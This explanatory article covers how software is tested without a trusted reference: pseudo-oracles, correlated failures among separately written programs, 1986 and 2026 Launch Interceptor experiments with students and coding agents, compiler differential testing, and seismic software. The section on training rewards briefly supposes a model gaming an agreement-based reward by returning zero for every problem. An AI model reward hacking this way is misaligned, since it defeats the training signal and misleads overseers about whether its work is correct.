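# Judging programs by their agreement when no trusted reference implementation exists

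## Testing a program when no correct version exists to compare it with

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and checking its outputs. Testers use the word "oracle" for any means of deciding whether a program's output on a given input is correct. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to a 1978 paper by William Howden. The most convenient oracle is a reference implementation, a program people already trust to give the right answers. Often nobody has one. A common substitute is to write or collect several programs for the same task, run them on the same inputs, and treat agreement as evidence that an output is right. By the 1980s engineers were doing this for reactor protection and aircraft landing systems. Since about 2022 the designers of AI systems that write code have relied heavily on it, because a language model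 can produce hundreds of programs for one task at little cost. Agreement is weaker evidence the more often the programs make the same mistakes.

### Oracles and why they go missing

Barr and colleagues define a test oracle as a partial function that returns a verdict of correct or incorrect for some tests and nothing for others. An oracle can be a person with a calculator, a formal specification, or last year's version of the same program. A crash is a weak oracle, since it exposes only obvious faults. Barr and colleagues measure real oracles against an imaginary one, the "ground truth", which covers every test and is always right. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct.

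In 1982 the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker described programs as "non-testable" when no oracle exists for them, or when using one would take too much work. Some of these programs, such as simulations of physical processes too complicated to solve by hand, are written to find an answer that nobody has yet. Others print too much output for anyone to check all of it. She also included programs whose tester has misunderstood what the program should do and therefore has the wrong oracle.

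A person who asks a language model for a program is usually in a similar position. They have a paragraph of English and perhaps two or three examples of input and output. For any other input, the right output is whatever a correct program would return, and that program is what they are asking for.

### The pseudo-oracle

In 1981, Martin Davis and Weyuker proposed writing a second program for the same task, separately from the first, and comparing their outputs. They called the second program a pseudo-oracle, because nobody knows that it is correct either. According to *A mapping study on testing non-testable systems* (Patel and Hierons, 2018), Davis and Weyuker saw that the second program could be much cheaper to produce than the first. Nobody will ship it, so it can be slow, and its programmers can use whichever high-level language lets them write it fastest.

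Barr and colleagues give a general form of this idea for any number of programs. The tester counts how many programs return the most common output and accepts that output if the count reaches a threshold. If the threshold equals the number of programs, they must all agree. A majority vote accepts an output that more than half of the programs return, and a plurality vote accepts the most common output however small its share.

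This method appealed to engineers because it could be automated. Knight (1987), in *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis*, reports work with Susan Brilliant on what they called comparison testing. A machine can generate random inputs, run every version on them, and flag only the cases where the outputs differ for a human to check, so a team can run far more tests than it could check by hand. Brilliant and Knight cite engineers who found that two versions of the SP-300 automatic landing system worked as ideal monitors for each other during testing. Brilliant and Knight also thought it reasonable, at first sight, to dismiss the method as "worthless (or worse)", because every version might return the same wrong output, and then nobody would be prompted to check it.

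### Wrong together, and wrong in the same way

Suppose the task is to count the days from 1 March 2023 to 1 March 2024. The right answer is 366, because 2024 is a leap year. One program ignores leap years and returns 365. Another handles leap years but counts both end dates, and returns 367. This is a coincident failure, because both programs are wrong on the same input, and a tester can detect it by comparing their outputs, which differ. A third program also ignores leap years and returns 365. The first and third programs have produced a shared wrong output, and a tester who compares only those two will not detect the error.

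Much of the older literature on software reliability counts coincident failures, in which several versions fail on the same input, whether or not their outputs match. This can make comparison look less effective than it is, because versions that fail with different outputs can be caught by their disagreement. In *A Practical Implementation of Maximum Likelihood Voting*, Kim, Vouk and McAllister treat shared wrong outputs separately. They call them "identical-and-wrong" answers and class those failures as unsafe because a voting procedure cannot detect them.

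In Barr and colleagues' terms, comparing two programs' outputs is neither sound nor complete, because it accepts a wrong output that both programs share and rejects a correct output whenever the other program is wrong.

Shared wrong outputs do not always hide a fault permanently. Brilliant and Knight examined the faults in a set of separately written programs and found that pairs of faults that behaved identically on every input were very rare. Far more often, two faults gave the same wrong output on some inputs but each also caused its own failures on others, so a tester who tries enough inputs will probably find one that separates them. Fixing one fault can also uncover another. In an example from Patel and Hierons, one fault produces matching wrong outputs on inputs 1 to 5, and a second could show up on inputs 5 and 6. Only input 6 reveals the second fault at first, but input 5 also reveals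 it once the first fault is repaired. They recommend rerunning the whole test suite after each repair.

### What a match is worth

A short calculation shows how much the value of agreement as evidence of correctness depends on shared mistakes. Suppose two programs run on one input that has exactly one right output. Each program is right with probability *p*, independently of the other. If both are wrong, their outputs match with probability *c*.

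Both programs are right with probability *p*², and then they agree. Both are wrong with probability (1−*p*)², and then they agree a fraction *c* of the time. If one is right and the other wrong, they must differ. So they agree with probability *p*² + (1−*p*)²*c*, and the chance that both are right, given that they agree, is

*p*² / (*p*² + (1−*p*)²*c*).

| Chance each program is right (*p*) | Chance two wrong outputs match (*c*) | How often the programs agree | Chance the agreed output is right |
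|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.01 | 36% | 99.6% |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 46% | 79% |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 42% | 9% |

When two mediocre programs are each right with probability *p* = 0.6 and their wrong outputs almost never match, their agreement is an excellent oracle, with about one error in 230 agreements. If the probability *c* that two wrong outputs match rises to 0.6, one agreement in five is an error. If the programs are also poor, agreement becomes evidence of error. The rate of agreement gives little warning of these problems, because when *c* is 0.6, the mediocre programs agree 46% of the time and the poor ones 42%.

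A match between the two programs raises confidence in an output above the starting value *p* only if *p*/(1−*p*) is greater than *c*. When *c* is 0.6, *p* must be above 0.375. If *p* is below that, a tester who learns that the programs agree should trust the output less than before.

The size of *c* depends partly on how many outputs a task allows. If there are *r* possible outputs and every wrong one is equally likely, as in the model that Kim, Vouk and McAllister start from, then *c* is 1/(*r*−1). A value of 0.01 corresponds to 101 possible outputs. For a yes-or-no task, *c* is 1 because only one wrong output is possible, and two programs with a *p* of 0.6 are right in 69% of the cases where they agree.

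Real mistakes tend to cluster on the same wrong answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with a third for random choice. On a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, they did so 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random choice. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports 87% for legal questions. These figures all come from quizzes. A program that returns a long list can be wrong in many more ways than a quiz question has options, so the 0.6 in the table is an illustration of heavy sharing, not a measurement of code. Kim, Garg and colleagues also found that more accurate models share more of their errors, which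 suggests that *p* and *c* may rise together.

The formula assumes that programs fail independently, but real programs don't. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) tested 48 agent-written programs and counted 429 inputs on which two or more failed, where independence predicted about 115. At the opposite extreme, the two programs are always right together or wrong together, and the chance that an agreed output is right is *p*/(*p* + (1−*p*)*c*). With *c* held at 0.6, moving from independence to this extreme lowers the chance from 79% to 71% for good programs (*p* = 0.6) but raises it from 9% to 29% for bad ones (*p* = 0.2), because whenever one program is right, the other is too. In practice, a shared misreading of the task will often raise *c* as well.

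### An alarm, a choice and a reward

Agreement has three uses, and they differ in how much they ask of it.

The oldest use is as an alarm, where the tester acts on disagreement. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) states that if two programs for the same specification give different outputs, at least one contains a bug. This holds for any *p* and any *c*, provided the task allows only one right output. The two numbers determine only how many failures go undetected. When the program under test is wrong, the alarm stays silent with probability (1−*p*)*c*, which is 24% when both numbers are 0.6 and 48% for the bad programs in the table. So a pair of programs whose agreements are right 9% of the time will still catch just over half of the failures in either one. The alarm does not show which program is at fault, so someone may have to debug both.

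Choosing among candidate programs is harder, and language models have made it the common case. A language model writes text piece by piece, drawing each piece from a probability distribution, so the same request can produce a different program each time. Sampling means making the request many times and keeping all the results. These results are the candidates, several attempts at the same task with none known to be correct, and a person or a rule must then pick one.

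A rule that picks the most common output works only if the right output is more common than any single wrong one. If wrong outputs are spread evenly over the possibilities, *p* need only exceed 1/*r*, but if they cluster, a higher *p* may not be enough. When two wrong outputs from the same model match with probability 0.6, at least 60% of the wrong outputs must be the same value. A model with *p* at 0.2 will then give that value in at least 48% of its samples and the right output in 20%, so drawing more samples only makes the wrong choice more certain. *Inferring Code Correctness from Specification* (2026) objects that methods that compare several generated programs assume incorrect programs will differ from each other, which may not be true.

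*Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025) describes TrickCatcher, a tool that looks for bugs in an existing program by running it alongside model-written variants. TrickCatcher considers only the variants whose output differs from the program's and takes their most frequent output as the expected one, so it never chooses the program's own output.

The evidence from question answering is discouraging for votes of this kind but does not rule them out. In the Colombian law test, a majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model, even though at least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) sampled single models 50 times per question. On a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, when at least 80% of the samples from GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, gave the same answer,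 that answer was wrong 48% of the time. There was still a weak positive correlation between agreement and correctness in every condition. For the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, the correlation was clearly stronger on competition mathematics, where answers run from 0 to 999 (0.52 to 0.59), than on the four-option questions (0.26 to 0.38). This fits the formula, since a larger set of possible answers should lower *c*, but the two sets of questions also differ in other ways.

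The most demanding use of agreement is as a training reward. In reinforcement learning, a model produces an attempt, the training system scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. For code, the score usually comes from tests. The training system runs each sampled program on inputs whose correct outputs it has, and rewards the program if it passes. For many problems nobody has supplied those outputs, so some researchers reward agreement instead.

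A false alarm wastes a tester's afternoon and a bad choice produces one bad program, but a bad reward changes the model that writes all the later programs. With *p* at 0.2 and *c* at 0.6, 91% of the rewards for agreement would go to wrong outputs. Training would then make those outputs more common, lowering *p* for the next round. The calculation above treats *p* and *c* as fixed, but training changes them. Even if the model doesn't start out with a common mistake, it could earn the full reward for agreement by answering every problem with a program that returns zero, if agreement is all it is rewarded for.

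## Programs written separately from one specification: the Launch Interceptor experiments of 1986 and 2026

In N-version programming, which Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed in 1978, several teams each write a program from the same specification. The finished product runs every version on each input and chooses the output by majority vote. Engineers expected large gains in reliability because they assumed that the versions would fail independently. If each version fails on one input in a thousand, two independent versions fail together on one in a million. Testers who used a second version as a pseudo-oracle relied on a similar assumption, that two programmers are unlikely to make the same mistake. In two early experiments, researchers treated an output as correct whenever their two versions agreed on it, so they could easily have missed cases where both gave the same wrong output.

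### Twenty-seven student programs

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported the first experiment designed to test independence. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program from the same specification. The task, which came from an aerospace company, was the Launch Interceptor problem, a simplified piece of an anti-missile system. The program receives a set of parameters and up to 100 points representing radar echoes. It checks fifteen conditions, such as whether some of the points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and combines the results to decide whether to launch an interceptor. The output is 241 yes-or-no values: a 15-by-15 grid, a list of fifteen and the launch decision.

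The students could use any textbook but were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each received fifteen worked examples and a routine for comparing real numbers at limited precision, so that rounding differences would not look like failures. Each finished program then had to pass 200 random test cases. The cases differed for each program, because using the same set for all of them might have filtered out the shared faults that the experiment was designed to detect.

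Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on the same million random inputs. They compared the outputs with those of a reference implementation, which they called the gold program. It came from an earlier experiment, where it had run several million test cases. A version failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 output bits differed from the gold program's. Each input represented an unusual radar event, and they estimated that a million such events would take about twenty years to occur in real use.

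Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, including six that never failed. The worst failed 9,656 times.

To test independence, they started from each version's observed failure rate, *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on. If failures are independent, the chance that no version fails on a given input is

*P*₀ = (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*₂₇).

The chance *P*₁ that exactly one version fails is a similar sum: for each version, its own failure rate times the chance that all the others succeed. The chance of a coincident failure is therefore *P* = 1 − *P*₀ − *P*₁, and over *n* inputs the expected number of them is *nP*. If *K* is the number observed, the test statistic is

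*z* = (*K* − *nP*) / √(*nP*(1 − *P*)),

which measures how many standard deviations the result lies from the prediction. The expected number was about 127, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post that compares this experiment with its recent repetition. The observed number was 1,255. That gives a *z* of 100.51, when anything above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

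Exactly two versions failed on 551 of those inputs, three failed on 343, and eight of the 27 failed together on two inputs. All the common faults that Knight and Leveson found in a preliminary analysis involved versions from both universities, so bad habits shared by students at one university are unlikely to explain them. Version 20, from Irvine, failed on all 323 inputs on which version 8, from Virginia, failed.

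Avizienis and some of his former students objected that the student programmers had worked casually and tested too little, and that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their versions failed less often than those in any of the critics' experiments that had reported failure rates. They also cited a NASA-led team that had tested 20 versions from four universities, written by a method close to the one the critics recommended. That team ran 921,000 inputs and also rejected the hypothesis that the versions failed independently. Knight and Leveson's own programs were small, between about 300 and 1,000 lines long, and they claimed their result only for the problem they had used.

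### Why separate programmers fail together

Knight and Leveson traced the failures to 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. One such fault arose in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A programmer can do this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is 180 degrees if that point lies between the other two and zero if it lies at one end. More than one student forgot one of these two possibilities. As a result, one of their programs failed 231 times and another failed 37 times, and whenever the second failed, the first did too.

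Programs can also fail together without containing the same mistake. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, found that apparently unrelated logical errors caused correlated failures, because some special inputs are difficult for several parts of the solution. They concluded that minor changes to the programmers' working environment would probably not reduce such failures much.

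Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown why we should expect this even when programmers work in complete isolation. They modeled writing a version as drawing one program at random from the population of all programs that people might write for a specification. θ(*x*) is the proportion of that population that fails on input *x*, so it measures how difficult the input is.

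If two versions are separate draws, the chance that both fail on a particular input *x* is θ(*x*)². So on any single input their failures are independent. A user, however, meets a stream of different inputs, and the chance that both versions fail on a random one is the average of θ² over all of them:

E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

The first term, E[θ]², is the product of the two versions' average failure rates. The second is the variance of θ, which is never negative and is zero only if every input is equally difficult.

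Suppose that on 1% of inputs half of all possible programs fail (θ = 0.5) and that no program fails on the rest. A random version then fails on 0.5% of inputs. Two random versions both fail on a quarter of the hard 1%, or 2,500 inputs in a million. That is 100 times the 25 in a million obtained by multiplying their individual failure rates (0.005 × 0.005). If the first version fails, the input must be a hard one, so the second version has a 50% chance of failing, not 0.5%.

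The factor of 100 depends on how rare the hard inputs are. If θ on the hard 1% were only 0.01, joint failures would be far less common, but still 100 times as common as if the programs failed independently. Eckhardt and Lee therefore warned against treating a low rate of coincident failure as a sign of independence.

The same quantity determines whether voting helps. A majority vote among three versions fails when at least two of them fail, which has probability 3θ² − 2θ³ on an input of difficulty θ. At θ = 0.1 this is 2.8%, compared with 10% for a single version. At θ = 0.5 it is 50%, the same as for a single version, and at θ = 0.6 it is 65%, which is worse than a single version's 60%. With more versions, voting helps more when θ is below 0.5 and hurts more when θ is above it. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's illustrations, where no input had a θ above 0.1, reaching a failure rate of one in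 a billion took seventeen versions, while the independence formula gave five.

The formula explains the correlation, but an engineer cannot use it to calculate the correlation for a new project. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that estimating θ for even one input would take many separately written programs.

### Making the programmers work differently

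Eckhardt and Lee's population assumes that everyone works in the same way. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed the versions to come from different methods, such as different programming languages or testing procedures. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and the chance that a version from method A and one from method B both fail is

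E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if the two methods tend to fail on the same inputs, and unlike a variance it can be negative. In the example above, suppose method B also has a hard 1% of inputs, with θ = 0.5, but only half of them are also hard for method A. Joint failures then drop from 2,500 to 1,250 in a million. With no overlap they drop to zero, which is fewer than if the methods failed independently.

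Nobody can count on a negative correlation. Littlewood and Miller found a positive one in data from the 1986 experiment. They did find a negative one in another experiment, in which researchers had planted errors, but Littlewood and colleagues call that case rather contrived.

Using different methods can even make a majority vote worse. Suppose there are three hard inputs and three methods, and each method always fails on a different two of the inputs. Two of the three methods are then wrong on every input, so a vote across the methods fails on all three inputs, while a vote among three versions from one method would fail on only two. Comparison does much better than voting here, because on each input one version disagrees with the other two, which is enough to alert a tester.

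### Coding agents repeat the experiment

Commissioning 27 programs was expensive in the 1980s, and few people did it again. A coding agent, a language model with tools for writing and running programs, can now produce a version for very little money. In June 2026 Ron and colleagues gave the 1986 specification to 23 models running in five agent systems, among them Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Gemini. The models ranged from small ones such as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each model made one attempt in Pascal, one in Python and one in Rust, for a total of 69.

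The researchers kept the fifteen worked examples, the comparison routine, the 200 acceptance cases and the million random inputs. They wrote their own reference implementation in Python and checked it with 82 tests. Forty-eight of the 69 attempts passed the acceptance cases. Of the other 21, twelve never produced the required program, five crashed and four gave a wrong output.

The 429 coincident failures among these versions, against a predicted 115, give a *z* of 29. Ron and colleagues could measure the correlation between two versions only if both failed at least once, which was true of 146 pairs written in different languages. In 81 of these pairs (55%), the two versions failed on exactly the same inputs. The published totals imply a figure of 40 out of 64 (63%) for pairs in the same language. Changing the agent system made a similar difference, as 65% of pairs from the same system failed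 on identical inputs, compared with 55% of pairs from different systems. In Littlewood and Miller's terms, changing the language or the agent system lowered the covariance only slightly.

### The mistake, on one triangle

Most of the shared failures came from the ninth and fourteenth of the fifteen conditions. The ninth is true if three selected points cannot all fit inside a circle of a given radius. For example, it is false for the points (0, 0), (8, 0) and (4, 2) and a radius of 4.5, because a circle of that radius centred at (4, 0) contains all three.

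1. The two points furthest apart are (0, 0) and (8, 0), at a distance of 8. The smallest circle that contains both has its centre halfway between them, at (4, 0), and a radius of 4.
2. The third point, (4, 2), is only 2 away from that centre, so it lies inside the circle. All three points fit in a circle of radius 4, and therefore in one of 4.5. The condition is false.
3. Many of the agents' programs computed the circumcircle instead, which is the circle that passes through all three points. Here its centre is (4, −3), and each of the points is exactly 5 away from it.
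4. Such a program compares 5 with 4.5, concludes that the points do not fit, and returns true.

One faulty Pascal version by Claude Sonnet 4.5 first checks that no two points are further apart than the diameter of the permitted circle. This check does not help here, because 8 is less than 9.

The mistake is easy to miss in testing. If no angle of the triangle is greater than 90 degrees, the circumcircle is the smallest enclosing circle and the program is right. If one angle is greater, the program is wrong only when the permitted radius is between the radii of the two circles, which are 4 and 5 in this case. A version with only this fault failed on 419 of the million inputs. At that rate, it had about a 92% chance of passing all 200 acceptance cases.

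Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. For the circumcircle, this seems too generous to the agents, since the requirement that three points fit inside a circle is clear enough. Their explanation is more plausible for a less common fault involving angles. Some versions written by Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the complementary angle with a threshold, where the reference compared the interior angle. The two tests are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but can give different answers in borderline cases with the limited-precision comparison routine. In 1986, four students made a similar mistake on the same task by comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles. Knight and Leveson blamed the students' grasp of numerical analysis, and thought none of the common faults came from ambiguity in the specification.

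### What voting gained

Ron and colleagues also tested whether voting is useful despite the correlation. They formed all 17,296 possible groups of three from the 48 versions and counted a failure whenever at least two of the three were wrong. The mean number of failures fell from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group of three, and 11,844 of the groups never failed. They call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is a useful strategy.

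Much of the improvement in the mean comes from one bad program, which failed on 10,469 inputs and accounted for 56% of all single-version failures. In a group of three, most pairs of partners outvote it. Of the 48 versions, 27 never failed, so a version picked at random had a 56% chance of having no observed failures. A group of three picked at random had a 68% chance.

The worst groups of three still failed 419 times. The published totals fit a pattern in which 18 of the 48 versions are wrong on the same 419 inputs. In this pattern, the 5,406 groups that contain at least two of the 18 lose the vote on all 419. One more pair of versions that fail together on ten other inputs would account for the other 46 groups that ever failed. Without the worst version, the remaining 47 average 173 failures each, and the pattern implies that groups of three drawn from them average about 123. Voting therefore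 removes 29% of failures for these versions, compared with 66% when the worst version is included.

Students' programs gained far more from voting, as the published counts from the two experiments show.

| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Mean failures per version, in a million inputs | 702 | 387 |
| Coincident failures, observed | 1,255 | 429 |
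| Coincident failures, predicted by independence | 127 | 115 |
| Most versions wrong on one input | 8 of 27 | 18 of 48 |
| When one version fails, chance that another chosen at random also fails | 2% | 15% |
| Mean failures for a vote of three | 37 | 131 |

The usual statistic counts an input once, whether two versions fail on it or eighteen. By that count the agents look more independent than the students, with about four times the predicted number of coincident failures compared with ten times for the students. The students' coincident failures mostly involved two, three or four programs out of 27, and a vote of three usually overcomes a fault that rare. On the agents' 419 bad inputs, θ is about 18/48, or 0.375, so the formula gives a vote of three a 32% chance of failing. A much larger vote would usually have been right, because the versions with the fault were still a minority. If a few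 more of the agents had made the same mistake, adding versions would have made the vote worse.

The agents' models had overlapping training data, and some belonged to the same family, which may be why so many agents wrote the same incorrect geometry code. The experiment cannot separate this effect from the difficulty of the task. It also used only one specification and one program from each combination of model and language.

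### The same inputs without a reference

A tester in 2026 with two of these versions and no reference would have compared their outputs. Of the 1,128 possible pairs, 777 contain at least one version that failed during the million runs. In 656 of those, the two versions failed on different sets of inputs, so their outputs must have differed at least once. Comparing outputs would therefore have exposed a fault in 84% of the 777 pairs, despite the correlation.

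In the other 121 pairs, the two versions failed on exactly the same inputs. The tester would have noticed these failures only if the wrong outputs differed. Ron and colleagues counted coincident failures rather than matching wrong outputs, but each bit of the output has only one wrong value. Two versions that get the ninth condition wrong on the same input therefore return the same wrong bit for it. If they have no other fault, their full outputs should match, and the tester would have seen them agree on all million inputs.

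The 1986 data support the same conclusion. One critic had argued that a vote gives a wrong result only if the versions make similar errors, and that Knight and Leveson had therefore counted too many failures. They replied that a system also fails when it produces no majority. They also recounted the failures with the versions voting on each bit separately, and reported identical results. If versions that failed together had usually been wrong about different bits, the correct versions would have won many of those votes.

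With three of the agents' versions, a tester who watched for disagreement would have done much better than one who accepted the majority answer. In 5,406 groups of three, the majority was wrong on the 419 inputs. One version was right in 4,590 of these groups, so a tester who investigated the disagreement could have drawn the triangle and found the fault. In the other 816, all three versions gave the same wrong answer, and the tester would have had no reason to look. A tester with all 48 versions would have seen them split 30 to 18 on each of the 419 inputs.

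Running more inputs helps only a little when faults are this similar. Shape of Code's *A model of fault experiences for a single functionality program* (2026) tested two generated programs, one in Rust and one in Pascal, that had each failed 421 times on the original random inputs. On five new sets of a million inputs each, their failure counts were equal for one set and differed by at most two for the others, so the two faults are not quite the same. But the total counts, 2,086 and 2,080, differ by only six, so disagreements between the programs may be extremely rare.

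Both experiments relied on a trusted reference program to count these failures, because the versions' outputs alone would not have been enough. Knight and Leveson acknowledged that they would have missed a fault common to all 27 versions and the gold program. They thought such a fault very unlikely, and noted that it would only have strengthened their conclusion. In the borderline angle cases, where two reasonable calculations gave different answers, the calculation used in the reference program determined which versions counted as having failed.

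## Comparing existing programs with each other: C compilers and seismic software

In both Launch Interceptor experiments, researchers had to commission the versions they compared. For many common tasks, rival companies and open-source projects have already written several programs, and a tester only has to collect them. A team that changes a program always has at least two versions to compare, the old and the new. *Software Reliability Through Fault-Avoidance and Fault-Tolerance* (Vouk and McAllister, 1990) recommends comparing their outputs, which should match wherever the team intended no change. A fault in both versions goes unnoticed, but the aim is only to find out whether the change broke anything.

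To find faults that a program has had from the start, testers need to compare it with programs written independently. They have done this with C compilers and with seismic data-processing programs, and agreement was much easier to interpret for the compilers.

### Random programs for C compilers

A compiler translates a program written in a language such as C into instructions that a processor can run. If the compiler is faulty, a correct program can give wrong results. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. A script compiles each program with several compilers and runs the compiled versions. Each version prints a checksum of the final values of the program's global variables, and the script compares these checksums. If the versions from two compilers print the same checksum and the version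 from a third prints a different one, the tester provisionally blames the third compiler. This method is called differential testing.

Comparing compilers works only if each test program has a single permitted output, and random C code can easily have more than one. The 1999 C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, such as overflowing a signed integer, after which the program has no defined meaning. Suppose *x* is the largest integer that fits in its signed type. Several compilers evaluated (*x*+1) > *x* as true without doing the addition. A compiler that did the addition could wrap round to the most negative integer and get false, and neither result would be a compiler error. The standard also lists 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where a compiler can choose among several options, such as the order in which a program evaluates a function's arguments.

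Csmith avoids these problems as it generates each program. It chooses each piece at random from a grammar for part of C and keeps only pieces that pass its safety checks. For example, it records which variables each expression might read or change. If it has written "p + func()" and the function might change p, the sum could depend on which side runs first, so Csmith discards the call and tries something else. Closing a loop can make earlier code unsafe, because that code will run again after the code that follows it. Csmith then rechecks the program and deletes statements from the end of the loop until the program is safe. Where it cannot predict a value, it adds runtime checks, such as wrappers around arithmetic that might overflow.

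The standard leaves another 114 choices to each compiler, including the width of an integer. Yang and colleagues thought it impossible to write realistic programs that depended on none of them, so they compared only compilers that made the same main choices.

In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to 11 compiler teams, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, both open-source compilers. GCC's developers gave 25 of the GCC bugs the highest priority, which blocks a release. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently generated wrong code for others.

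Of the 281 GCC and LLVM bugs, only the 95 that produced wrong code can be credited to comparison. The other 186 made the compiler itself crash, which a tester can see without a second compiler. In one example of wrong code, the GCC shipped with a 2008 release of Ubuntu Linux compiled a test of whether 1 is greater than 255 so that it returned true. It did this at every optimisation level, so comparing only that compiler's own settings would not have revealed the bug.

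### Did a majority of compilers ever agree on a wrong result?

Yang and colleagues never saw a majority of compilers, or even two unrelated compilers, produce the same wrong output. They contrast this with the correlated failures that Knight and Leveson found. They hypothesise that most compiler bugs are in code that works on an intermediate representation, the compiler's internal form of the program. These forms differ a lot between compilers, so two teams are unlikely to write the same faulty optimisation.

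Their bug counts fit this explanation. Developers had traced 225 of the GCC and LLVM bugs to a particular part of the compiler, and only ten were in the front end, which reads the C text. Two teams seem most likely to misread the same sentence of the standard when writing the front end. But Yang and colleagues had aimed Csmith at the optimisers, and they admit that it is poor at finding departures from the standard, so their bug counts provide little evidence about shared misreadings.

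The count of zero is strong evidence about cases where the compilers disagreed, because the researchers checked by hand the programs that exposed failures and would have noticed if the majority was wrong. Some doubt remains even in these cases. If 3% of wrong-code bugs produced the same wrong output in an unrelated compiler, a random sample of 95 would still contain none of them about 5.5% of the time (0.97⁹⁵).

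Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they would have missed an error shared by every compiler, but they consider such an error unlikely because they never saw even two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output. That inference is reasonable if bugs arise independently in each compiler, but weaker if a confusing rule in the standard could lead every team to make the same mistake.

The CompCert compiler provides a partial check on majority voting. Machine-checked proofs show that much of its translation preserves a program's meaning. Csmith found errors in the unproved parts of early versions, but about six processor-years of testing found no wrong code from the version under development in early 2011. If the ordinary compilers had all made the same mistake in one of those tests and CompCert had not, CompCert's result would have differed from the majority's, and a check by hand would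 have shown that the majority was wrong.

### Nine seismic packages

Companies search for oil and gas by recording echoes from underground rock and processing the recordings on computers. They kept their software secret from competitors, so by the early 1990s there were about fifteen large commercial packages, written separately in Fortran from the same or similar published mathematics. Les Hatton and Andy Roberts tested nine of these packages on the same data and published the results in 1994.

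*The T-Experiments* (Hatton, 1997) describes how the researchers compared the seismic packages. The processing has about 30 steps, each of which works on the output of the previous one. Fourteen steps used published algorithms, and the researchers compared the packages' results after each of these. A 46-page document specified the order of the steps and the value of every setting. Each package had about 750,000 lines of code, of which the experiment probably used 150,000. Every company had a written testing policy.

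| Point of comparison | Approximate spread between packages |
|---|---|
| After reading the data from tape | 0.001% |
| Fourth point | 8% |
| Sixth to tenth points | 30–100% |
| After a later step that compresses the data | 20% |
| Final output, which a geologist interprets | 100% |

On this scale, people could see the differences in a plot once the spread reached about 5%. The packages agreed to six significant figures at the start but to only one or two at the end, and geologists needed about three to position a well. Hatton warned that a company could drill a $20 million well in the wrong place. *How Reliable is Scientific Software?* (Wilson, 2021) quotes the 1994 paper's estimate that disagreement grew by about 1% for every 4,000 lines of code.

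Differences between computers do not explain this, because an earlier project had run a single package on several machines and compilers and its outputs agreed to four figures. Some outputs were also shifted by one or two time steps relative to others, a typical result of a programming error in which positions in an array are miscounted. The researchers corrected for these shifts before calculating the spreads, so the table does not include them. They also reported several of the remaining discrepancies to the packages' developers. Each time, the developers found a fault that had been there for some time, and fixing it removed the discrepancy.

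Comparing the packages was therefore a good way to detect errors, but a vote among them would have been hard to trust. One package did badly throughout, but several others were each furthest from the rest at different points. The outputs also formed distinct groups, and the largest group was not necessarily right. The true structure of the rock was unknown. In *Defects, Scientific Computation and the Scientific Method*, Hatton recalls that each repair brought the packages closer together, but nobody could say what they were converging on. Even drilling would not settle the matter, because it disturbs the rock.

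The 1994 paper called the disagreement "nonrandom", which Wilson takes to mean that the programmers of different packages made similar mistakes. Hatton's own account supports the more limited claim that the differences tended to follow patterns in the underlying data, so a geologist could have mistaken them for real features of the rock. Shared mistakes might explain why the outputs formed groups, but so might different and equally reasonable ways of doing the calculation.

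### Why numbers are harder to vote on

Computers store most decimal fractions only approximately, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose three sensors report leaks of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 litres a second, and a program must close a valve if the total exceeds 0.6. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, a program that starts with the first two readings gets 0.6000000000000001 and closes the valve, while one that starts with the last two gets 0.6 and leaves it open.

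A tester who requires the totals to match exactly will get a false alarm, because neither programmer has made a mistake. The usual remedy is to treat numbers as equal if they differ by less than a set tolerance. A tolerance of 0.001 removes this false alarm, but it also hides a fault that makes every total 0.0005 too high.

The valve is a worse problem because the first program closes it and the second leaves it open. If the final output is the flow through the valve, one program might print 0 and the other 100, and any tolerance wide enough to accept both would be useless. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson showed in *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software* (1989) that nothing can guarantee consistent decisions between versions that base them on comparisons of finite-precision results. A vote can therefore fail to produce a majority even when every version is correct.

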